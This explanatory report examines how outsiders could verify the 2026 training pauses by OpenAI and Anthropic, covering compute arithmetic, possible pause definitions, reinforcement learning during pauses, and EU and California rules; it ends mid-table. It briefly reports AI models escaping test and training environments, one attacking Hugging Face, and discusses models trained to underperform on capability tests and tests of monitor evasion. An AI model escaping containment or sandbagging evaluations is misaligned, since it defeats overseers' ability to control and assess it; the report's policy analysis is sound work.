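# Verifying that a frontier AI developer has stopped training or scaling

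## Why is a company's word that it has stopped training not enough?

Verifying a training pause means checking from outside whether an AI company that says it has stopped training its most capable models has done so. The question was mostly hypothetical until 2026, when two leading American developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), announced that they had halted or postponed some of their most advanced training for safety reasons. A rival may slow down too in response to such an announcement, or a government may put off a law. But almost everything outsiders know about these pauses comes from the two companies.

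### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI went first, telling reporters in early August that it was pausing some work on an unreleased model, Astra, because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed the company had told the administration about the delay.

OpenAI gave details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), including two reasons for the pause. First, one of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Second, early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal safety rulebook. OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at this level, according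 to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's statement covers several stoppages:

- For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning (RL), a late stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold and gave no starting date.
- It kept many Astra research jobs on hold until they met a stricter security standard.

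Smaller training runs, evaluations and the Astra work that already met the standard continued. OpenAI did not mention pretraining, the long first stage of training. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Slamming on the brakes, OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks"), reported that part of the halted work had already resumed by the time of the statement. Fortune's headline described the halt as lasting two weeks. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, called it indefinite and quoted OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Both descriptions were defensible because they fit different runs.

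The September pause was a separate event. An internal research model found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed RL training and internal use of them on 1 October, according to a Reuters story that KSL published as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Reuters dates the escape to 2 September, though. If the halt followed the escape, it lasted at most eleven days by TechSpot's date, or up to about four weeks by Reuters'.

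OpenAI paused twice, each time with a different trigger and scope. The two pauses may still have overlapped. The large RL run that was on hold in August could have been among the work that restarted in October, but Reuters does not mention it. At the end of September, Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also held back a model from customers. That is different from a pause in training, because a company can keep a finished model off the market while it trains the next one.

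On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the forum LessWrong. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he did not present it as a halt to AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether a delayed start counts as a pause depends on the definition.

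Outsiders received little that they could check. OpenAI's August statement gives figures on its new monitoring system, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, but the statement includes no record of chip use, no training logs and no outside confirmation that any run had stopped. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Their findings concern how well OpenAI contains its models, and would look the same whether or not training had paused. Anthropic gave dates and reasons for its delay, and has begun to host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's.

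The timing of the announcements made checking even harder. OpenAI announced the October restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so anyone who believed in mid-October that the September pause still held was wrong.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets those weights. Developers train on AI chips, which are processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel, and they connect many thousands of these chips into a cluster to work on one model together.

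Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the longest. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Software measures the error, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The cluster repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chips fail often in a job of this size, so developers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, from which they can restart. A developer can therefore stop a run and resume it six weeks later without losing progress.

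Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, which doesn't change its weights. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference because the model has to produce attempts for the grader to score. OpenAI's two pauses mainly concerned post-training, while Anthropic delayed pretraining.

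Compute is the amount of calculation that a job uses. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Each token costs about two operations per weight for the prediction and about four more for the corrections. Inference needs only the prediction, so it costs about 2 × N × D. (For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N counts only those.)

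Pretraining a hypothetical model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, the run would take about 83 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), which is five weeks on 100,000 chips or most of a year on 10,000. In theory, the finished model could process 60 trillion tokens for customers with the same number of chip-hours. Total compute therefore limits what a developer could have done with its chips, but doesn't show which of the possible jobs they did.

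### What counts as evidence

Verification involves a claim, a verifier (whoever checks the claim from outside) and evidence. The claim has to be specific enough to refute. For example, "no RL run on this model took place between these two dates" is easier to refute than "we have slowed the pace of scaling." Evidence helps only when it would probably look different if the claim were false.

This is where a company's word falls short. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is secretly training. The company then publishes a statement that it has stopped. If an honest company and a cheating one would both publish that statement, the verifier has learned nothing, and the chance is still 20%. Now suppose there is an inspection that honest companies pass 95% of the time and cheats pass 60% of the time. After a pass, the chance of cheating is

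(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

which is not much of an improvement. If cheats passed only 5% of the time, the figure would drop to about 1%. The value of an inspection depends heavily on how often a cheat would get through it.

A public statement carries a little weight because lying is risky. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post made this argument about Anthropic. One argued that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. Another doubted that Amodei would sacrifice the company's reputation for a minor gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. The reputational argument is therefore weakest when a secret run would matter most. Both arguments also assume that someone would discover the lie, which is what verification is supposed to make possible.

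A verifier can miss a violation or accuse a company that complied. Given the same evidence, reducing the risk of one error raises the risk of the other. A verifier that treats every odd reading as cheating will catch more violations, but it will also accuse more honest companies. False accusations also become more likely as the number of inspections grows. If a verifier inspects 50 clusters, and each inspection has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, even if nobody has cheated. A missed violation lets the company that cheated get ahead. But a false accusation can also end a pause, because a company that is blamed despite complying has less reason to keep complying.

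### Why absence is hard to prove

No single document can prove that a developer carried out no forbidden training run, because that claim covers every chip the developer could have used, anywhere, for the whole period. To check it, a verifier needs a complete list of those chips and needs to know what each one was doing. Proving that a forbidden run did take place requires only one genuine checkpoint from it.

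Small gaps in the list matter. If a developer with a million chips accounted perfectly for 95% of them, the other 50,000 could complete the hypothetical pretraining run above in about ten weeks. Chips that the developer can use but the verifier doesn't know about are called undeclared compute. Verifying what the declared chips are doing is a separate problem, because a company that has paused normally keeps serving customers and running small experiments, often on the same kind of hardware used for training.

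Big training runs also have gaps between them anyway. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to post-training them, as it would have done in any case. Settling this would take not only proof that no pretraining took place in December but also evidence of what Anthropic had planned for that month, such as dated schedules or chip reservations from before the decision. Liu reported a similar suspicion about OpenAI in August, when some people online wondered whether "paused for safety" could become the standard excuse for a training run that was going badly. In both scenarios the training really has stopped, and the doubt is about whether the company gave anything up by stopping. That doubt matters to someone deciding whether to reward the company for its restraint, but not to a verifier who only wants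 to know whether the model is advancing.

### Reasons to doubt the companies

Writing about Anthropic's delay, Amodei said that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

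Money adds to the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI announced its August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Liu relayed reports that OpenAI's investors were disappointed. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. This financial strain could explain why OpenAI would keep training despite announcing a pause. One could also read it as evidence that the pause was sincere, since a company under that much strain would hardly stop training for show, but that argument assumes OpenAI did stop.

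The companies' positions have also changed. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped the promise in February 2026, as Axios reported. In August, days before OpenAI's announcement, it still insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. By November it was delaying a model. Each change may have been sincere and even sensible, but a verifier can't assume that a stated policy will stay the same.

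When four leading American AI companies endorsed a possible pause in September, critics immediately objected. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes their reasons. Some found it odd that the companies warn of catastrophe while raising enormous sums. Others, including the White House adviser David Sacks, argued that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could preserve their lead. If so, a company might benefit from announcing a pause and gain even more by breaking it.

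### Three kinds of verifier

The public, a rival company and a foreign state might all want to check the same pause, but they start with different access and would require different proof.

The public has the least access. It sees company statements, product releases and what journalists can find out. Few people could interpret a training log, so the public needs an intermediary whose competence and independence it accepts. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator, but Olson reports that skeptics object to METR's financial and personal ties to the company.

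A rival company is well equipped to judge a developer's claim that it has stopped training, because it trains similar models and knows roughly how long a run takes and which excuses are plausible. It needs to learn of a violation quickly, since after three months it may already have lost its lead. But a rival is also the last party a developer wants to show its weights, methods or plans. The evidence therefore has to show that a run stopped but not reveal how the run worked, and it has to come through an inspector both companies accept.

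For a foreign state, the stakes are military as well as commercial. It has intelligence services and satellites, which other parties lack, but it may have no right to enter a data center or question an employee. The developer's own government might also help hide a training run. An American auditor's approval could satisfy an American rival but carry little weight in Beijing. Washington would likewise have no more reason to take a Chinese developer's word than Beijing has to take OpenAI's, and Olson reports an expectation that China would be unlikely to join any voluntary pause.

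## What exactly has to stop during a pause?

The parties have to agree on what the developer has promised not to do before anyone can check a pause. Anthropic postponed one pretraining run, OpenAI mainly halted reinforcement learning, and some critics would call neither a pause. Current proposals would forbid one or more of five things: new pretraining, training runs above a certain size, models above a certain capability level, the use of new models to build their successors, and research that makes AI more capable.

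### No new pretraining

Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model but not the rest of its research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety-related projects. Losing those people probably slows its other work too, but a verifier looking only for pretraining would not notice that slowdown.

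That verifier would look for a job that starts from fresh weights and occupies many thousands of connected chips for weeks, which makes it easier to spot than most jobs. But a developer could also take an old checkpoint, train it on several trillion more tokens and call the work "continued training", so the rule has to state whether that counts.

The bigger weakness of a ban on new pretraining is that post-training can continue. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's own measurements, concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 predict text about equally well after pretraining. But GPT-4o scores 127 on a scale of overall capability and o3 scores 149, and much of that gain came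 from reinforcement learning (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). A ban on new pretraining that began after GPT-4o might not have prevented o3.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has tried to estimate the effect of Anthropic's delay. In the group's model, a six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

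### No run above a compute threshold

The best-known draft of a compute limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China with two thresholds:

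- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, training needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, training is free.

The upper threshold is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the hypothetical pretraining run described earlier would use 120 times the threshold.

A verifier would have to know where the chips are and how much training each has done. The draft therefore provides for tracking chips from the factory onward and for inspectors with continuous physical access, at least at first. It also bans clusters larger than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so small hidden clusters pose little threat to the upper limit, though 16 chips could reach 10²² FLOP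 in 18 days. A data center with 100,000 such chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so an inspector who visited once a month would be very unlikely to catch it.

Smaller runs, inference and all existing models remain legal, so the threshold restricts progress less over time as developers find ways to get more capability out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their limit will improve. A higher threshold can fail immediately. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A pause defined as "no run above 10²⁶" would have allowed nearly all of that training. Its effect also depends on whether post-training counts toward the total.

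### No model above a capability level

Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, so several proposals would limit capability itself. For example, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Choosing a numerical threshold for such a rule is difficult.

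OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models, and base shared safety standards on, perplexity. Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. The model reads text that it did not see in training and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tester records the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over all n tokens:

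log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Researchers also call this average the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's log-perplexity figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The company expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

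Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would commit not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a given milestone. Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. An employee of METR, speaking personally and quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, preferred it for this reason. The test takes little compute, but the verifier needs the model as it stood at the end of pretraining, proof that it is the right model, and test text that the developer has not trained on.

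Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

First, loss does not reflect capability gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.90) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). A limit on loss alone would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140, as Faisal reports.

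The second drawback is that a developer can easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 describes this objection in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes a 'speed limit' for AI, Anthropic responds"). Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Unusually for a safety test, a developer trying to cheat would want a bad score.

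Third, a cap on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that developers could also use the pause to find better training methods.

These objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Ivanov also found that such a limit might still slow progress considerably. He fitted a line predicting capability from perplexity and release date for 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A perplexity cap could cut the speed of progress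 roughly in half at most (the 95% range for the remaining speed is 35% to 75%). Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to closed models, especially if a cap gave developers a reason to focus entirely on post-training.

Kaplan would add a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. To measure capability, he suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the index's creators, Anthropic's internal version, the source of the scores above, relies mostly on private benchmarks and is not directly comparable with the public index. To use such an index, an outsider would need access to every unreleased model, and would get the score only after training. A developer could also train a model to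 do badly on the test. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks to expose hidden ability, and having automated auditors look for signs that it was trained to do badly.

### No use of a new model to build the next one

AI models now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei proposes legislation that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Gangwar (2026) confirms in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day version, which Lifland describes as an experiment.

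No training has to stop under such a rule. A developer could start the largest pretraining run in history on the first day of the waiting period, and if people and older models did the work, a verifier would have to report full compliance.

The verifier would need the date on which each model finished training and a record of everything the model did inside the company afterward. Someone would have to decide which of those tasks counted as AI research and development. AI Futures Project thinks that auditors could learn to do this with some practice. But if an engineer asks the new model to fix a bug in software that serves customers and also feeds training runs, auditors might disagree about whether that is product maintenance or a violation. It is also unclear when the rule should start to apply. Post-training can continue for months while the developer already has usable checkpoints, so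 a rule that begins when training "finishes" might not cover the most useful months.

In Lifland's projections, a 14-day wait has a larger effect than the pretraining delay. If a developer kept it up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

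### No research that advances capabilities

The broadest definition of a pause forbids research. MIRI's draft agreement includes such a ban because algorithms could keep improving under a compute limit alone. The ban covers research that advances AI toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

A verifier would have to find out what thousands of researchers are working on. A good idea may need only a whiteboard and a few chips, so the evidence would have to come largely from interviews, internal documents and employees willing to report violations. Safety research would remain legal, but AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities. Ordinary engineering can also advance training. If a team finds a way to serve customers with half the chips, the same method reduces the chips needed for reinforcement learning, which consists largely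 of inference. A ban strict enough to stop such advances would also forbid harmless product improvements.

AI Futures Project offers two ways to avoid having to judge research. One is to require a company to use its chips only for inference for outside customers and leave the rest idle. A verifier would not have to determine what an experiment was for, because any experiment on the company's chips would be a violation. The company could still stockpile AI-generated data for later training, and its engineers could go on making inference more efficient. An outside firm posing as a customer could also generate training data and send it back. The rule would stop safety experiments as well.

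The other option reserves, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work. A company that used the 25% to advance capabilities would pay for all of the research, and its competitors would benefit from it. But companies might keep their best code out of the safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the experiments less useful.

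### Pacing or pausing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. By that standard, a company could train continuously and still comply.

Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, they would resume research and development as slowly as they could without losing to China.

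Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a full stop would let authoritarian states build the technology first. Lifland expects to need many years, far longer than the American lead. They could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic's delay was worth much even if they agreed on all the facts about it.

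The dispute is hard to settle because the more meaningful definitions are mostly harder to check. A verifier can look for a large pretraining run because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Checking a perplexity limit requires access to the model, checking a waiting period requires records of how people use the model, and checking a research ban requires knowing what researchers are thinking about. The all-inference rule partly avoids this trade-off because it is so broad, but few companies would volunteer for it.

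### A clause that a verifier could apply

For a voluntary pause by one company, a compute limit that covers every stage of training is probably the best compromise. The clause below uses MIRI's thresholds but counts only training done during the pause, since otherwise any change to an existing frontier model would break the limit. On the chips assumed earlier, 10²⁴ FLOP is about 700,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of the hypothetical pretraining run. The second limit, about 3% of what 100,000 chips could do in the same three months, stops the developer from spreading a large effort over many models.

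Anthropic could break this clause by doing enough reinforcement learning, even while keeping its promise to delay pretraining. A developer that kept to the clause could still improve its algorithms and stockpile data, so a verifier should certify only that large-scale training has stopped.

> 1. From 00:00 UTC on 1 February 2027 until 00:00 UTC on 1 May 2027, the Developer will not use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train any one model, including all copies and versions of it. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all count, as does the inference that reinforcement learning requires.
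> 2. The Developer will not use more than 10²⁵ FLOP for all training combined during this period.
> 3. These limits cover the Developer, its affiliates and anyone training on its behalf, on any chips in any country.
> 4. The Developer will declare to the Verifier, in advance, any model it intends to train with more than 10²² FLOP during this period.
> 5. The Developer may serve customers and evaluate models without limit, provided it does not change the models' weights or use the outputs for training during this period.
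> 6. The Developer may exceed a limit to repair a dangerous flaw in a model already in use, but only with the Verifier's prior written consent.

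## Do reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and small experiments break a pause?

A limit that counts every kind of training, like the clause above, is stricter than anything OpenAI or Anthropic promised in 2026. Both companies continued some development work during their pauses. Whether such work undermines a pause depends mostly on how much it can improve an existing model.

### How reinforcement learning improves a model

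*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) divides RL into generation, assessment and training. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch. A program or another model scores them, and software updates the weights. The updated model then attempts the next batch, and the loop repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the average score of a group of attempts from each attempt's score. For example, if two of eight attempts at a math problem are right and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt then gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. (GRPO usually also divides these numbers by the spread of the scores.) The update makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight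 attempts fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The developer therefore needs a supply of tasks that the model can solve only some of the time.

Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time, while the update can process a finished attempt all at once. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step. The share depends on how much the model writes. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes the training of two Cantonese models, in which generation took 23% to 37% of the time in a brief first stage and 81% to 87% in the main stage, where the models wrote longer reasoning.

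By the rule of thumb given earlier, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes about 6. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the same figures. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP, even when it takes 80% of the time, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

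A cluster doing reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating text, just as it would for a customer. The main difference is that the text is then used to update the model's weights. A developer can also generate the text on one group of chips and update the weights on another. An inspector who saw only the first group would see only inference, which nearly every pause permits.

### What post-training adds and what it costs

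According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, all the gains came from post-training. OpenAI's own perplexity data, described earlier, support this account.

A company can also improve a model it didn't pretrain. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built both Composer 2 and the better Composer 2.5 on the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with public weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Part of the gain may come from further pretraining on code, which Cursor did before the RL.

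Training a model in a narrow skill can take very little compute. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) started from a model with 30 billion weights, of which it uses about 3 billion on each token. The researchers fine-tuned it on 338,000 worked solutions and then ran 200 steps of RL, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each. That makes about 205,000 attempts of at most 160,000 tokens. Even with a generous allowance for the extra compute that long texts require, the whole job probably took less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft treaty doesn't restrict training. The model is far smaller than a frontier model, though, so the result doesn't show that anyone could advance the frontier with so little compute.

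There are few figures for the share of compute that frontier developers use for RL. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that the best share for RL rises from about 20% of total compute at 50 million weights to about 28% at 680 million. That trend may not hold at a trillion weights. In the theoretical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best RL share first rises with the compute budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share. The balance can be very different for a developer that starts from someone else's pretrained model. The Cantonese project used 1,697 chip-hours for its main RL stage and 327 for continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training combined.

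How much more RL would help is disputed. Early in 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that performance on a wide variety of RL tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, as it does in pretraining. Each tenfold increase in training time would then bring roughly the same gain. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that RL is a poor replacement for pretraining. He estimates that a developer needs about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the effect of letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. The research group Epoch AI replies that there is little data on RL scaling, and that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls fast.

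Amodei and Ord could both be right about the shape of the curve. If gains are logarithmic, a developer that has done little RL can improve its model a lot during a pause, while one that has already done a great deal will struggle to multiply the amount of RL and so will probably gain less.

### Gains with little or no training

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Anthropic has alleged that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose (cited in Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If each exchange held 2,000 tokens, training the hypothetical trillion-weight model on them would take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.13% of its pretraining. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a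 year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

Distillation by itself mostly brings a weaker model closer to a stronger one. But a developer can also have a model reason at length about hard problems, keep the correct solutions and train the same model to reach them faster. Those solutions are synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model. Producing them is inference, so a developer could stockpile them during a pause.

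Longer reasoning can improve results without any training. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics before and after RL. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained model scored 41 percentage points higher than the original. With about 64,000 tokens, it scored 22 points lower, because it had learned to stop early while the original kept improving with longer reasoning. Training on easier problems preserved more of the model's ability to reason beyond the shorter limit. In this case, RL mainly taught the model to use fewer tokens, and anyone willing to pay for more inference could have got better results without it.

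Better tools can also make a fixed model more useful, such as software that lets it search a codebase, run tests and try again after an error. None of the training limits discussed so far would stop a developer from building such tools or making inference faster. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that speculative decoding made generation up to 1.77 times faster and whole RL steps up to 1.41 times faster in tests, with no visible loss of accuracy.

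Customers and researchers can therefore keep getting more out of a model during a training pause, but the pause can stop the developer from turning those gains into new weights.

### How existing rules count later training

California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers, took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions starting in January 2027, according to National Law Review. The codified text published by Counsel Stack defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a broader concept of modification. The version summarized by the California State Assembly treated giving a model access to tools or data as a "post-training modification".

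SB 53 counts later training, such as fine-tuning and RL, toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by calling that training something else. But the threshold only determines which companies have to publish safety information. It doesn't limit how much they may train, and once a model has passed it, further RL doesn't change the model's legal status.

The European Union's AI Act also uses a cumulative count. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the compute. They also say that an outside company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original's training compute normally becomes the legal provider of the modified model. This one-third test doesn't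 apply to the original developer, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) confirms. Everything a developer does to its own model after the large pretraining run counts as part of the same model's life. A company could therefore promise "no new models" in this sense and still do unlimited RL on its existing ones.

The guidelines are more useful on which compute to count. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. The same logic would cover failed RL attempts. Developers are allowed to leave out evaluations, training a teacher model for distillation, training models that grade RL attempts, and exploratory research that contributes only lessons for the researchers. Those exclusions make sense for describing one finished model, but a pause that copied them would exempt a lot of the work that leads to the next model.

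The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding. They were still in use in July 2026, when Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) described their lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models as current. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, as of April, the Commission had not committed to updating the systemic-risk threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

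### When the freed chips go to reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer announces a pause and cancels the pretraining run described earlier, which would have used 100,000 chips for five weeks. It instead uses the chips for five weeks of RL on its last model, which also has a trillion weights and took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain.

Assume that generation takes 80% of the time and that updates run at the same speed as pretraining. The updates then use 20% of the canceled run's compute, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough to train on 4 trillion tokens. Generating those tokens adds 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 3.2 × 10²⁵. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 400 million attempts. Whether this breaks the pause depends on what the developer promised:

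| Definition of the pause | Does the RL run break it? |
|---|---|
| No new pretraining | No |
| No new run above 10²⁶ FLOP | No |
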